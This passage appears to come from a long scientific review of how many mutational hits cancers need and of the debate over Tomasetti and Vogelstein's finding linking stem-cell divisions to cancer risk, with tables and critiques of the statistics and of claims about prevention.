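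Under the multistage formula, incidence that stays constant with age means that only one hit remains. Yasui and Liu infer that people at this point have a stable number of cells one hit short of cancer, which they call precancer cells. In their model, each person's risk rises as age to the power *k* − 1, then levels off at the same value for everyone.

Pancreatic cancer in American women shows how such people together produce a steep population curve. Yasui and Liu set *k* at 7 and the level at 0.5% a year. The best fit had three groups of women reaching the level at ages 65, 75 and 85, who make up 2.57%, 5.70% and 11.42% of the population, respectively. The table gives the number of cases each group would contribute per 100,000 women per year.

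| Age | Level reached at 65 | Level reached at 75 | Level reached at 85 | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 65 | 12.9 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 36 |
| 75 | 12.9 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 68 |
| 85 | 12.9 | 28.5 | 57.1 | 98 |

The total rises about 25-fold between ages 45 and 85, a log-log slope of 5.0. The 1954 formula would give six hits for that slope, but the model has seven, and the risk of each woman in the first group has not changed since she was 65.

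Yasui and Liu then fitted the model with *k* set at 4, 7, 10 and 13 to 17 combinations of cancer and sex, covering nine types of cancer. They compared the fits with a score that rewards closeness and penalises extra parameters. A *k* of 10 was among the best fits in 16 combinations, while 7 and 13 were each among the best in 13 combinations. A *k* of 4 was among the best only for melanoma in women. Incidence data therefore cannot distinguish seven hits from thirteen when the model allows people to differ.

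Part of the reason is that the model is flexible, with three to six adjustable group sizes for 11 data points. It also cannot determine the height of the level, because doubling it to 1% a year halves the size of each group and leaves the curve unchanged. The poor fits at *k* = 4 do not show that cancer needs more than four mutations. Yasui and Liu think that clones expand while risk is rising, which would also make the rise steeper. The model doesn't fit every cancer. For instance, testicular cancer peaks in early adulthood, and Hodgkin lymphoma has two peaks decades apart.

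Yasui and Liu conclude from the level risk that the last hit is the rate-limiting event. They argue that cells close to cancer are common while cancer is rare, so the final step must be very unlikely. Their main example is a study by Alicia Braxton and colleagues, who found an average of 13 precursor growths per cubic centimetre of pancreas, or hundreds in a whole adult organ.

Constant rates have been observed in second kidneys and in relatives' breasts, but the conclusion about the last hit is still a hypothesis. A constant rate suggests that one step is left, but does not show that this step is slower than the earlier ones. The rate is the number of precancer cells multiplied by each cell's yearly chance of the last hit, and neither is known. The precursor growths do not answer the question, because a growth with one or two drivers may still be several hits away from cancer.

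Yasui and Liu also offer a hypothesis for why risk stops rising, which is that a few highly competitive clones eventually fill a tissue's stem-cell compartments and the number of precancer cells then stays the same. The best evidence comes from blood, where Emily Mitchell and colleagues estimated that the number of contributing stem cells falls from between 20,000 and 200,000 to fewer than 20 by the age of 75. But the risk in the second kidney was level even in people first diagnosed before 40. Clones would have to take over these people's kidneys several decades earlier than they take over the blood, and Yasui and Liu have no measurements showing whether they do.

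Under this hypothesis, relatives would have to reach their level at about the same age, although each of their cells collects mutations at random. Yasui and Liu reason that many different sets of drivers must therefore give cells similar advantages, so a given cancer has no single list of required mutations. They also suspect that the last hit may not be a mutation, because lung cancer incidence stays roughly constant after people stop smoking. This is the most speculative part, since a multistage model in which smoke speeds up two of five hits also predicts roughly constant incidence after quitting.

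### Groups whose cells mutate faster

Tomasetti and colleagues avoided the age curve by comparing groups of people who get the same cancer but whose cells mutate at different rates. If each of *k* hits comes *r* times as fast in one group, its incidence should be *r*ᵏ times as high. Then

*k* = log(ratio of incidences) / log(ratio of mutation rates)

Suppose one group's cells mutate three times as fast as another's and its cancer incidence is 27 times as high. Since 27 is 3³, the cancer takes three hits. The number of cells at risk and the basic mutation rate are the same in both groups, so they cancel out, which helps because both are uncertain. The incidence comes from epidemiological studies and the mutation rates from tumour sequencing. This method gave three hits for adenocarcinomas (cancers of gland-forming cells) of both the lung and the colon.

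This method counts only the hits that happen faster in the high-mutation group. A chemical change that silences a gene, for example, might not become more common when copying errors do. If only two of three required hits happened three times as fast, incidence would be nine times as high and the calculation would give two hits instead of three. The result is therefore a lower limit on the number required.

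The calculation can also overestimate the number of hits. If the same exposure made half-altered clones three times as large, incidence would be 81 times as high and the calculation would give four hits. Smoking may do both, as it appears to help some mouth clones spread. The result is also sensitive to the measured ratio of mutation rates. With a 27-fold difference in incidence, a ratio of two instead of three would give 4.8 hits, and a ratio of five would give 2.0.

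Even so, three is a credible figure for the colon, because Moolgavkar and Luebeck's models with growing clones point to it as well.

### Counting drivers in tumour genomes

Most mutations in a tumour's genome have nothing to do with the cancer, so counting them does not show how many hits the cancer needed. *The essential molecular requirements for the transformation of normal cells*, a review, describes an early survey by Tobias Sjöblom and colleagues of 13,023 genes in 11 breast and 11 colorectal cancers. The tumours had an average of about 90 mutated genes each, and only some of these genes contributed to the disease.

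Martincorena and colleagues estimated how many mutations in cancer genes are drivers by comparing the number of protein-altering mutations with the number expected by chance, the same comparison that had revealed drivers in eyelid skin. In 689 breast cancers, 369 known cancer genes had 1.95 times as many protein-altering mutations as expected. Of every 195 such mutations, 100 would be expected by chance, so the other 95, or 49%, are drivers. This method estimates the number of drivers but does not identify them.

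This method would fail if harmful mutations often killed their cells, because the lost mutations would hide part of the excess. The team found that this hardly ever happens. The average tumour had lost less than one protein-altering mutation this way, under 1% of the total.

Across 24 types of cancer, tumours had an average of about four driver substitutions, which are changes to a single DNA letter that alter a protein. The averages ranged from fewer than one in thyroid and testicular cancers to more than ten in endometrial (womb lining) and colorectal cancers. About half of these drivers were outside the 369 known cancer genes. Small insertions and deletions of DNA added about 0.7 drivers per tumour in the known genes.

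Every cancer needs at least one hit, so an average below one is too low to be the number required. The count omits lost or duplicated pieces of chromosome, rearrangements, chemical silencing of genes and inherited mutations. If a child inherits a faulty copy of *RB1* and a cell then loses the other copy along with a piece of chromosome 13, the resulting tumour took two hits but would be counted as having none.

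In other tumours, the count is probably higher than the number required. Martincorena and colleagues found that tumours with more mutations also have more drivers, although the number of drivers rises much more slowly than the total. The extra drivers may be unnecessary, or each driver may have a weak effect, so that more are needed. *Geographic and age variations in mutational processes in colorectal cancer* reports that tumours diagnosed later in life have 1.21 times as many driver mutations as early-onset ones. If both groups need the same number, some of the older patients' drivers were unnecessary.

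Tumours do not seem to pick up most of these extra drivers while they spread. Martincorena and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of drivers between stage I tumours, which are small and local, and stage IV tumours, which have spread to distant organs.

### Searching for combinations of genes

Several computer scientists have looked for the required set directly by searching for groups of genes that are all mutated in many tumours but in few normal samples. The search is difficult because about 20,000 genes can form nearly 7 × 10¹⁵ sets of four. Prabhu, Vatai and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for (Genomic) Needles in a Haystack*, ran it on up to 147,456 processor cores of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Their program abandons a partly built set as soon as no tumour has mutations in all of its genes.

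Researchers choose the size of the gene sets before running these searches, so the results do not measure the number of hits. Prabhu and colleagues used estimates by Ramu Anandakrishnan and colleagues (2019), who had calculated from the distribution of mutations among tumours that cancers need between two and nine hits, with four for bladder cancer. But on new samples, sets of two, three and four genes each correctly identified 85 to 86% of bladder tumours. Sets of four wrongly flagged 19% of normal samples as tumours, compared with 7% for sets of two.

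The result is similar for colon cancer. Willemsen, Abeywickrama and Anandakrishnan (2026), in *Identifying Multi-Hit Cancer Drivers Without Massive Parallelization*, ran the search on an ordinary computer in under a minute. On a scale where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is no better than chance, sets of three, four, five and six genes scored 0.93, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89, respectively.

A later experiment suggests that a gene set's success at recognising tumours is not good evidence that its genes cause cancer together. Willemsen, Ho and Abeywickrama (2026) drew random sets from the genes mutated most often in tumours and kept up to ten of the best. In five tests on breast and prostate cancer, this crude method did nearly as well as an earlier search on a supercomputer, scoring 0.67 on average against 0.69.

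The 2019 estimates also fit badly with the drivers that Martincorena and colleagues counted in known cancer genes.

| Cancer | Hits estimated in 2019 | Driver substitutions per tumour, known cancer genes |
|---|---|---|
| Endometrial | 2 | 3–4 |
| Colon (right-hand column includes rectum) | 3 | 3–4 |
| Bladder | 4 | 3–4 |
| Thyroid | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| Sarcoma (cancers of bone and soft tissue) | 8 | fewer than 1 |
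| Mesothelioma (mostly of the lung's lining) | 9 | fewer than 1 |

The cancers with the fewest driver substitutions supposedly need the most hits. If both columns are right, nearly all the hits in a sarcoma must be of kinds that the second column leaves out. Some of these could be chromosome changes, but seven or eight per tumour is a lot to assume.

### Making a cancer cell on purpose

Researchers can also make the changes themselves and see when a normal cell becomes malignant. *The essential molecular requirements for the transformation of normal cells* describes experiments on cells from the lining of the human airway. Five changes together were enough to make these cells malignant: extra CDK4, a protein that pushes cells to divide; extra telomerase, an enzyme that maintains the ends of chromosomes; a mutated *TP53*; and cancer-promoting forms of the growth genes *KRAS* and *MYC*.

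This shows that five changes can be enough, but a different, smaller set might also work. More changes may be needed in the body than in a laboratory dish, which has no immune system and no normal tissue to confine a clone. The five changes also help explain why sequencing can give a lower number. At least two of them increase the amount of a protein without altering it, so a count of protein-altering mutations would include at most three.

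Three to six required changes is a reasonable estimate for common adult cancers such as those of the lung and colon. The mutation-rate comparison supports the lower end, and the airway experiment shows that five can be enough. The age curve adds little, because slopes of 5 to 6 are compatible with anywhere from two to thirteen hits. The estimate of two hits for retinoblastoma is much firmer, because Li and colleagues tested it directly in their miniature retinas.

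## Do organs whose stem cells divide more often get more cancer?

If some hits come from copying errors, a tissue whose stem cells divide more should accumulate hits faster and get more cancer. An American's lifetime risk of cancer varies by tissue, from 6.9% for the lung to 0.6% for the brain and nervous system and 0.00072% for the cartilage in the voice box. Carcinogens cannot explain all of this variation. The lining of the small intestine is exposed to far more of them than the brain is, yet its cancers are a third as common as brain tumours.

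In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein compared lifetime risk with the number of stem-cell divisions for 31 types of cancer and found a strong correlation. Other researchers objected to the statistics, the data and the pair's conclusions about prevention.

### Counting a lifetime of divisions

For each tissue, Tomasetti and Vogelstein searched the literature for two numbers: how many stem cells the fully grown tissue has (*s*) and how many times each one divides after that (*d*). They estimated the lifetime total as

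*s* × (2 + *d*) − 2

The product *s* × *d* covers normal cell replacement, and the remainder, 2*s* − 2, covers growth from a single precursor cell. *Elucidation of Factors Affecting the Age-Dependent Cancer Occurrence Rates* gives the remainder as 2 + 4 + 8 + … + *s*, the sum of the cell counts after each doubling. This sum is about twice the number of divisions that growth takes, but the difference matters only in tissues such as the brain, whose stem cells hardly divide once growth ends.

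The table gives some of the inputs to *Lack of Correlation between Stem-Cell Proliferation and Radiation- or Smoking-Associated Cancer Risk* (Little, Hendry and Puskin, 2016), which come mostly from the 2015 data.

| Cancer | Stem cells | Divisions of each after growth | Total divisions | US lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell skin cancer | 5.8 billion | 608 | 3.6 trillion | 30% |
| Colon | 200 million | 5,840 | 1.2 trillion | 4.5% |
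| Lung | 1.2 billion | 5.6 | 9.3 billion | 6.6% |
| Oesophagus | 860,000 | 1,390 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% |
| Thyroid | 65 million | 7 | 590 million | 1.1% |
| Brain | 135 million | 0 | 270 million | 0.6% |
| Bone | 4.2 million | 5 | 29 million | 0.035% |

A tissue can accumulate many stem cell divisions by having many stem cells that rarely divide, as in the lung, or few that divide often, as in the oesophagus.

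### What a correlation of 0.80 measures

On logarithmic scales, the correlation between total divisions and lifetime risk was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a rising straight line. The line accounted for 65% of the variation (the square of the correlation), with a 95% confidence interval of 39 to 81%. This interval is probably too narrow, because some of the 31 cancer types share an organ. Bone cancer appears five times, once for the whole skeleton and once each for the arms, legs, head and pelvis. Colorectal cancer appears three times, because people with either of two inherited conditions have separate entries.

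The 65% describes differences between tissues, not the share of cancers that happen by chance. If a pollutant raised the risk of every cancer tenfold, every point on the logarithmic plot would move up by the same distance and the correlation would still be 0.80, although the pollutant would now cause 90% of all cancers. PBS pointed out at the time that many headlines could lead readers to confuse the two. Tomasetti and Vogelstein later wrote, in *On the slope of the regression between stem cell divisions and cancer risk* (2017), that they had never suggested that most cancers arose by chance. Their original text was less careful, saying that the chance effects of DNA copying appeared to be the major contributor to cancer in humans.

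A correlation of 0.80 between the logarithms of risk and stem cell divisions also leaves a lot of room for other causes. In *Statistical Problems in a Paper on Variation In Cancer Risk Among Tissues*, Altenberg (2018) argued that the correlation would still be 0.80 if an unknown protective factor, unrelated to the number of divisions, cut risk by up to about 30,000-fold in some tissues and not at all in others. In the actual data, lung cancer in smokers is 16 times as common as the fitted line predicts, and adenocarcinoma of the small intestine is only 2% as common as predicted.

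### What the hit arithmetic predicts

Suppose cancer needs *k* hits and each has a chance *u* per division. A line of stem cells that divides *d* times gets any one hit with a chance of about *u* × *d*, and all *k* with a chance of about (*u* × *d*)ᵏ. With *N* such lines in the tissue, the lifetime risk is

risk ≈ *N* × (*u* × *d*)ᵏ

as long as the result is small. The hits must be independent, and the formula ignores the growth of clones. Since the total number of divisions is *N* × *d*, we can rewrite it as

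risk ≈ (*N* × *d*) × *d*ᵏ⁻¹ × *u*ᵏ

So when cancer needs more than one hit, the total number of divisions does not fix the risk. It also matters how many of those divisions happen in the same line. Here are two imaginary tissues with the same total, for a cancer that needs three hits at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per division:

| | Many cells, few divisions | Few cells, many divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ |
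| Divisions of each | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total divisions | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Chance that one line gets all three hits | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Lifetime risk | 0.001% | 10% |

The risk differs 10,000-fold, because each line in the second tissue divides 100 times as often and the rewritten formula contains *d*².

Observed cancer risks in the oesophagus and lung do not match the formula's predictions. *A Simple 3-Parameter Model for Cancer Incidences* (Zhang, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller version of the formula that also counts the divisions each line of cells goes through while the tissue grows, about 30 for the lung and 20 for the oesophagus. With the stem-cell numbers in the first table and three hits for both tissues, this version predicts about 40 times as much cancer in the oesophagus as in the lung. But Altenberg's figures imply lifetime risks of about 0.2% for squamous cancer of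 the oesophagus and 0.45% for lung adenocarcinoma in nonsmokers, so the lung gets about twice as much.

### The shallow slope

Across tissues, cancer risk rises roughly with the square root of the total number of stem-cell divisions (the log-log slope is 0.53). If every division in every tissue carried the same small risk of cancer, the slope would be 1, and doubling the number of divisions would double the risk. Under the multi-hit formula, the slope should be 1 for the number of stem cells and *k* for the number of divisions of each.

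Little and colleagues estimated separate log-log slopes of cancer risk, 0.54 for the number of stem cells and 0.52 for the divisions of each. If cancer needs five to seven hits, the slope for divisions per cell should be 3.1 to 3.5. This prediction already allows for clones that grow faster with each hit, which makes risk depend less steeply on mutation. With a slope of 3.1, ten times as many divisions per cell would raise the risk about 1,200-fold, compared with about 3.3-fold in the data. They concluded that the data conflict with the multistage model if all these cancers need the same number of hits.

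Tomasetti and Vogelstein rejected the calculation. They compared the 1954 multistage model to the aether, the medium through which physicists once thought light travelled. They also objected that Little and colleagues had ignored tissue growth and assumed the same number of hits for every cancer. To show how much that assumption matters, they supposed that cancers of the bone, ovary, thyroid, gallbladder, brain and lung need two hits and all the others three. After they adjusted the risks for this difference, the slope of risk against total divisions rose from 0.5 to 1.8.

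The reply is sound in principle. Each extra hit multiplies the risk by roughly *u* × *d*. For a colon stem cell with 5,840 divisions and one mutation per million divisions, that is about 0.006, so needing one more hit makes colon cancer roughly 170 times rarer. If tissues whose stem cells divide often need more hits, their risks will be lower than the division count suggests and the line will be flatter. Little and colleagues thought the line would look too flat only if these tissues needed fewer hits, which they considered unlikely because an animal could not tolerate a rapidly dividing tissue in which a single mutation led to cancer. They seem to have had the direction backwards, so their own expectation supports the reply.

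But Tomasetti and Vogelstein's reply only assumed, for illustration, that some tissues need two hits. Tomasetti's 2015 comparison of mutation rates had given three hits for lung adenocarcinoma, not two. The 2018 model by Zhang and colleagues offers some support. Fitted to American incidence, it gave 5.5 hits for colorectal cancer, 4.5 for the oesophagus, 3.1 for the most common thyroid cancers and 2.8 for lung adenocarcinoma. These fits are partly circular, because the team fixed the number of stem cells and their division rates at the 2015 values, so the number of hits had to account for some of the remaining differences in incidence.

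### Comparing cancers within one part of the body

If tissues differ in how many hits they need or how well they resist cancer, comparing cancers in the same part of the body is fairer. Noble, Kaltz and Hochberg (2015), in *Peto's paradox and human cancers*, sorted 24 cancers into nine anatomical sites, such as bone, skin and pancreas. They left out high-risk groups such as smokers and added three cancers that were missing from the 2015 data. Within a site, the slope was 0.86 (standard error 0.14), which is compatible with 1. The number of divisions explained 68% of the variation alone and 89% together with site. Sorting the cancers by cell type instead did not help.

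A slope near 1 agrees with the multi-hit formula for cancers that need the same number of hits in cells dividing at the same rate, since only the number of cells then differs. But the 24 cancers are spread across nine sites, fewer than three per site on average, and a model with a separate level for each site can easily fit so few points.

The risk per division differed greatly between cancers, from less than 10⁻¹⁴ for adenocarcinoma of the small intestine to about 10⁻¹¹ for bone and thyroid cancers. Tissues with more divisions tended to have a lower risk per division. Noble and colleagues suggest that natural selection has given these tissues better protection, as it may have done for large animals. They also suggest that risk levels off at around 0.5% for cancers without a known strong cause, though a curve that levels off fitted the data no better than a straight line.

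The way a tissue renews itself could provide some of the protection. According to *Minimising mutation load as a mechanism for low-dose hyper-radiosensitivity and induced radioresistance*, Derényi and Szöllősi showed in a model that a tissue with enough cell types, each dividing more slowly than the last, can keep mutations nearly as low as one that never renews itself.

Zhang and colleagues plotted each tissue's cancer risk up to ages 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 against the number of stem cell divisions by each age. For most tissues, the line was much steeper than the one across different tissues, and the correlation for all ages and tissues together was only 0.51. They concluded that the number of stem cells multiplied by the divisions of each cannot be a simple causal explanation of risk.

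This fits the multi-hit formula. As a person ages, the number of stem cell lineages stays the same but each divides more times, so risk should rise with the *k*th power of the number of divisions, where *k* is the number of hits. With six hits, doubling the number of divisions between ages 40 and 80 raises risk 64-fold. The formula works far better for one tissue over time than for comparing tissues, which must therefore differ in their number of hits, mutation rate or defences.

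### The extra risk score

Tomasetti and Vogelstein also tried to identify the cancers that environment or inheritance makes more common than cell division alone would. They multiplied the base-10 logarithms of lifetime risk and total divisions to get an "extra risk score". For colon cancer, it is −1.35 × 12.07, or about −16.3. A clustering program sorted the 31 cancers into nine with high scores and 22 with low scores. They attributed the nine partly to environment or inheritance and the 22 mainly to copying errors. They wrote that prevention was unlikely to be very effective for the 22 and that doctors should concentrate on finding those cancers early.

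Altenberg showed that the order of the scores depends on the unit of time. With the figures in the first table, basal cell skin cancer scores −6.6 and lung cancer −11.8, so skin cancer has more "extra risk". If we measure both risk and divisions per thousandth of a lifetime, or about a month, each logarithm falls by 3. The order then reverses, with skin cancer at −33.6 and lung cancer at −29.1. Across the whole list, the rank correlation between the old and new scores is only 0.24. Extra risk should mean more cancer than the number of divisions predicts, and a product of logarithms does not measure that, even if a lifetime can be defended as the natural unit.

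The obvious replacement is each cancer's distance above or below the fitted line. Noble and colleagues used this measure, and they report that Tomasetti and Vogelstein proposed a similar one after publishing their paper. Ranking cancers by this distance put most of the same ones near the top, including lung cancer in smokers and colorectal cancer in people with inherited conditions. Altenberg calls the agreement between the two rankings a coincidence of this data set.

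A better score does not justify the advice about prevention, because a cancer can lie on the line and still have a large avoidable cause. The height of the line already includes any avoidable causes that many tissues share. Little and colleagues point out that melanoma, acute myeloid leukaemia and oesophageal cancer all had low scores, although each has strong environmental causes.

### Radiation and smoking

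Little and colleagues reasoned that if a high score means the environment matters more in a tissue, the score should be correlated with the harm from known carcinogens. They took the radiation risk for ten cancers from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, and the smoking risk for 12 cancers from a study of British doctors. They compared these risks with the score, the number of stem cells and the number of divisions. Only one of 37 comparisons was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce.

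Tomasetti and Vogelstein replied that a high score gives no reason to expect sensitivity to any particular carcinogen. Liver cancer's high score, for example, does not mean that radiation or smoking plays a larger part in it than in other cancers. They also welcomed the result, arguing that if the environment had produced the original correlation, the harm from radiation and smoking should have increased with the number of divisions, and it did not.

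Their first answer is convincing, but in the second they treat a lack of significance as a lack of effect. An analysis of ten or twelve cancers could easily miss a real link. In one version of the radiation analysis, the correlation with lifetime divisions was 0.66 but still not significant. Smoking is also a poor test because its effect depends on where the smoke goes. Among the doctors, current smokers had 180 more lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year than former smokers. The next highest difference, for cancer of the oesophagus, was 14.

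### Errors in the division counts

Nobody has counted all the stem cells in a human organ, so the estimates could be far off. Tomasetti and Vogelstein tested how much this matters by adding random errors of up to 100-fold in either direction to every estimate. Over 10,000 trials, the median rank correlation between stem cell divisions and cancer risk was still 0.67, compared with 0.81 for the original estimates.

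Random errors in the counts also flatten the line, as Altenberg notes, and might explain why the slope is 0.53 instead of 1. But the same errors weaken the correlation. Errors large enough to reduce a true slope of 1 to 0.53 would keep the correlation below about 0.73, even if the true relationship were perfect, and the observed correlation is 0.80. Given that correlation, random error could have flattened a true slope of at most about 0.8. With 31 cancers, chance could explain the difference between 0.8 and 1, but hardly the difference between 0.8 and 3.

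Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying substantial carcinogenesis of genetic and environmental factors*, argue that the errors in the counts of stem cell divisions are not random. The counts come from laboratory studies of mouse and human tissue, whereas genes and environment change how many stem cells people have and how often they divide. Liu and colleagues collected the risks of 17 cancers from 423 registries in 68 countries and ranked each cancer's risks from the lowest registry to the highest. At each rank, they calculated how much of the variation in risk between cancers the laboratory counts could explain. They attributed the rest, which was at least 92% at every rank, to genes and environment.

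The 92% includes everything the counts fail to explain, such as differences between tissues in the number of hits and mistakes in the counts, so it doesn't measure the effect of genes and environment. The figure is also higher because Liu and colleagues measured variation in the risks themselves instead of their logarithms. On an ordinary scale, a few common cancers account for most of the variation, while on a logarithmic scale a tenfold difference counts equally for rare and common cancers. Neither scale is wrong, but the 65% and the 92% measure different things.

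Better counts of cell divisions would help more than another statistical model. *An improved epigenetic counter to track mitotic age in normal and precancerous tissues* describes a method that uses chemical marks on DNA to estimate how many times the cells in a sample have divided. The researchers compared the method's estimates with the division rates that Tomasetti and Vogelstein used for 13 tissues.

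### Other cancers and other countries

The 2015 study left out breast and prostate cancer, two of the most common, because its authors could not find reliable division rates. It also used only American cancer risks. Science News' *Random mutations play large role in cancer, study finds* reports that critics thought the result might change if the study included those cancers or used data from countries with different infections and other exposures.

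In 2017 Tomasetti, Vogelstein and Lu Li repeated the analysis for 17 cancers, including breast and prostate, in 69 countries with 4.8 billion people. The correlation between stem cell divisions and cancer risk was positive and statistically significant in every country, with a median of 0.80. It was typically 0.72 in Asia and Africa and 0.82 in Europe. It was also higher when the analysis covered a whole lifetime (0.80) than when it stopped at age 75 (0.75). The researchers attribute the increase with age range to stem cells in bone and brain dividing little after growth, while those in other tissues keep dividing as cancer becomes more common.

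Finding the correlation in 69 countries answers the objection that it was peculiar to the United States or to the choice of cancers. But the 69 results are not independent, since every country's calculation used the same 17 division counts. They also don't show that the environment matters little, because if every cancer were three times as common in one country as in another, the two countries would have exactly the same correlation.

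### Testing the idea in mice

People who inherit a faulty copy of *APC* are about 30 times as likely to get cancer in the large intestine as in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. By the 2015 estimates, their large intestine has about 150 times as many stem-cell divisions as their duodenum. Mice with an inherited *Apc* mutation get more tumours in the small intestine than in the large intestine, and in mice the small intestine also has more stem-cell divisions.

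Liqin Zhu, Richard Gilbertson and colleagues tested the idea in mice, as described in St. Jude's *Stem cell propagation fuels cancer risk in different organs* (2016). They used a protein called Prom1 to mark cells in the major organs. The marked cells were active stem cells in a few organs and mature cells that did not divide in others. The team then introduced cancer-related mutations into the marked cells, without using any carcinogen. Only marked cells that acted as stem cells produced cancer, and how often an organ developed tumours depended on how much new tissue its mutated cells generated over a lifetime.

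This experiment is much better evidence than a correlation across human organs, because the researchers controlled which cells had the mutations. But since they introduced the mutations, the experiment cannot show that copying errors would have produced them. It shows that a cell with the right mutations is more likely to lead to cancer if it keeps producing descendants, which could be because a growing clone has more cells in which later mutations can occur.

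Damage to the liver activated resting stem cells there and greatly increased the risk of cancer, so an outside cause can act by making cells divide. Stem cells in newborn mice were also far less likely to become cancerous than the same cells in adults. The team introduced the mutations at one day and 60 days of age, according to *Precision Oncology, Artificial Intelligence, and Novel Therapeutic Advancements*, a conference report. If this holds in people, a division during growth should add less cancer risk than one in adulthood, but the 2015 formula treats them alike.

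### Do mutations follow divisions?

Tomasetti and Vogelstein's explanation requires tissues with more divisions to have more mutations. According to Marriott's *Lifestyle vs bad luck* (2016), Blokzijl, de Ligt and colleagues (2016) found that human adult stem cells acquired mutations at a fairly constant rate, even in organs with different cancer rates. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that organs differ in cancer risk simply because their stem cells make different numbers of copying errors. It also agrees with Yoshida's figures for neurons, which never divide but gain as many single-letter changes a year as blood stem cells.

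Hao, Wang and Di (*Distinct mutation accumulation rates among tissues determine the variation in cancer risk*, 2016) compared 41 cancer types using tumour sequences from 5,542 patients, and found that cancer risk rose roughly in proportion to the number of mutations. But the preprint *Cancer Etiology* (2017) concluded that the number of gene mutations explains the variation in risk poorly. Tumour mutations are an indirect measure of stem cell divisions, because they include mutations caused by sunlight and smoke and those that arise after the cancer has begun.

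*Variation in cancer risk between organs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the growth of clones in healthy tissue explains why some organs get more cancer than others, using samples from nine organs of five people aged 85 to 93. The study measured clone size by the average share of a sample's DNA that carried each mutation, which is higher when one clone fills more of the sample. Organs with larger clones did not have a higher lifetime risk of cancer (correlation −0.37, not significant). For example, the oesophagus had larger clones than the colon and rectum but a lower risk. We would expect this if many of the largest clones carry mutations, such as those in *NOTCH1*, that spread well but rarely lead to cancer.

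Across the seven organs with suitable data, the correlation between stem-cell divisions and cancer risk was 0.99. With only seven points, however, a single organ with far more divisions and cancer than the others can produce a correlation close to 1.

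## How much cancer is due to copying errors, and how much can be prevented?

In January 2015, many reporters misread Tomasetti and Vogelstein's paper on stem-cell divisions, reporting its 65% figure as two-thirds of all cancers when it was a share of the variation in risk between tissues. Otis Brawley, then chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society, told The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer research, that the paper was correct but hard to understand. He worried that readers would give up on healthy habits. He also said Vogelstein had told him "point blank" that the paper's data could not show what share of cancers comes from lifestyle.

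Johns Hopkins University, where both researchers worked, shared the fault with reporters. It put "bad luck" in the title of its press release and later added a clarification. The medical blog Science-Based Medicine blamed the university and the two researchers for encouraging the simple version.

### Dividing up the driver mutations

Two years later, Tomasetti, Li and Vogelstein tried to estimate the shares directly, using tumour genomes instead of stem-cell counts. They divided driver mutations into those that come from the environment (including smoking and diet), those that people inherit, and replicative mutations, which are errors a cell makes when copying its DNA. For 32 types of cancer, weighted by how common each is in the United Kingdom, they attributed 29% of driver mutations to the environment, 5% to inheritance and 66% to copying errors.

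The method compares mutation rates. If an exposure makes cells mutate *x* times as fast, then (*x* − 1)/*x* of the mutations in exposed people are due to it. For example, if smokers' tumours have three times as many mutations as nonsmokers', two-thirds of the mutations in a smoker's tumour are due to smoking.

For lung adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer, the team attributed 35% of driver mutations to copying errors, with a confidence interval of 30 to 40%. Where they lacked data, they chose assumptions that attributed more mutations to the environment, such as that a poor diet causes as many extra mutations as smoking does. They illustrated the result with 20 representative patients. The environment had caused every driver mutation in eight patients, some of them in ten patients, and none in two.

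| Cancer | Drivers from environment or inheritance | Drivers from copying errors | Cases that are preventable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 65% | 35% | 89% |
| Pancreas (the main type) | 23% | 77% | 37% |
| Prostate | under 5% | 95% | none known |
| All 32 types, UK | 34% | 66% | 42% |

The team estimated the effects of known environmental and inherited causes and attributed all the remaining mutations to copying errors, so mutations from an undiscovered carcinogen would be counted as copying errors. They defended this by arguing that copying errors must be common because a cell makes about three mutations each time it divides. That rate makes it likely that copying causes some of the remaining mutations, but it does not show that copying causes all of them.

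The calculation also leaves out causes that promote cancer without mutating DNA. In *Reports that cancer is ‘mainly bad luck’ make a complicated story* (Walsh, 2017), an article for Cancer Research UK, Richard Gilbertson compares a mutated, dividing stem cell to a vase that falls off a shelf and breaks. Someone may have pushed the vase, and in cancer the push could be tissue damage that makes a resting cell divide.

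### Why a share of mutations is not a share of cancers

Suppose a lung tumour needs three driver mutations, and smoking causes one and copying errors cause the other two. Copying errors then account for two-thirds of the driver mutations, but without smoking the cell would have had only two, and the cancer would not have developed.

By the same reasoning, the 29% figure is a poor measure of how much cancer can be prevented. If every cancer has three driver mutations and 29% of all drivers are environmental, the average cancer has 0.87 environmental drivers. These could all be in 29% of patients, with three each, or spread across 87% of patients, with one each. The environment could therefore have caused at least one driver in anywhere from 29% to 87% of cancers.

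Tomasetti, Li and Vogelstein made this point themselves by imagining a planet where nobody inherits a cancer mutation and the environment is perfect. Someone then introduces a chemical that makes cancer ten times as common, so 90% of cases are preventable. They calculated that copying errors would still cause 40% of driver mutations. A simple calculation gives similar figures. If cancer needs three driver mutations, each must occur about 2.15 times as often to raise the risk tenfold, because 2.15³ is about 10. Copying errors then cause 1/2.15, or 46%, of the driver mutations. If cancer needs only two, the figure is 32%.

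The gap between an exposure's share of driver mutations and its share of cases widens as the number of hits rises. An exposure that doubles the rate of every hit causes half the driver mutations, however many hits a cancer needs, but it causes 75% of cases of a two-hit cancer, 88% for three hits and 98% for six. *Cancer types with high numbers of driver events are largely preventable* compares the number of hits inferred from each cancer's age curve with the share of its cases due to modifiable causes. The finding in its title fits this arithmetic but is weak confirmation, because age curves are a poor guide to the number of hits.

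Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin, biostatisticians at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, had already objected to dividing up cancer by cause. They used the example of phenylketonuria, as the NIH Intramural Research Program reported in 2015. People with this inherited condition cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in ordinary food. The disease requires both the faulty gene and the food, so genes and the environment each account for 100% of cases.

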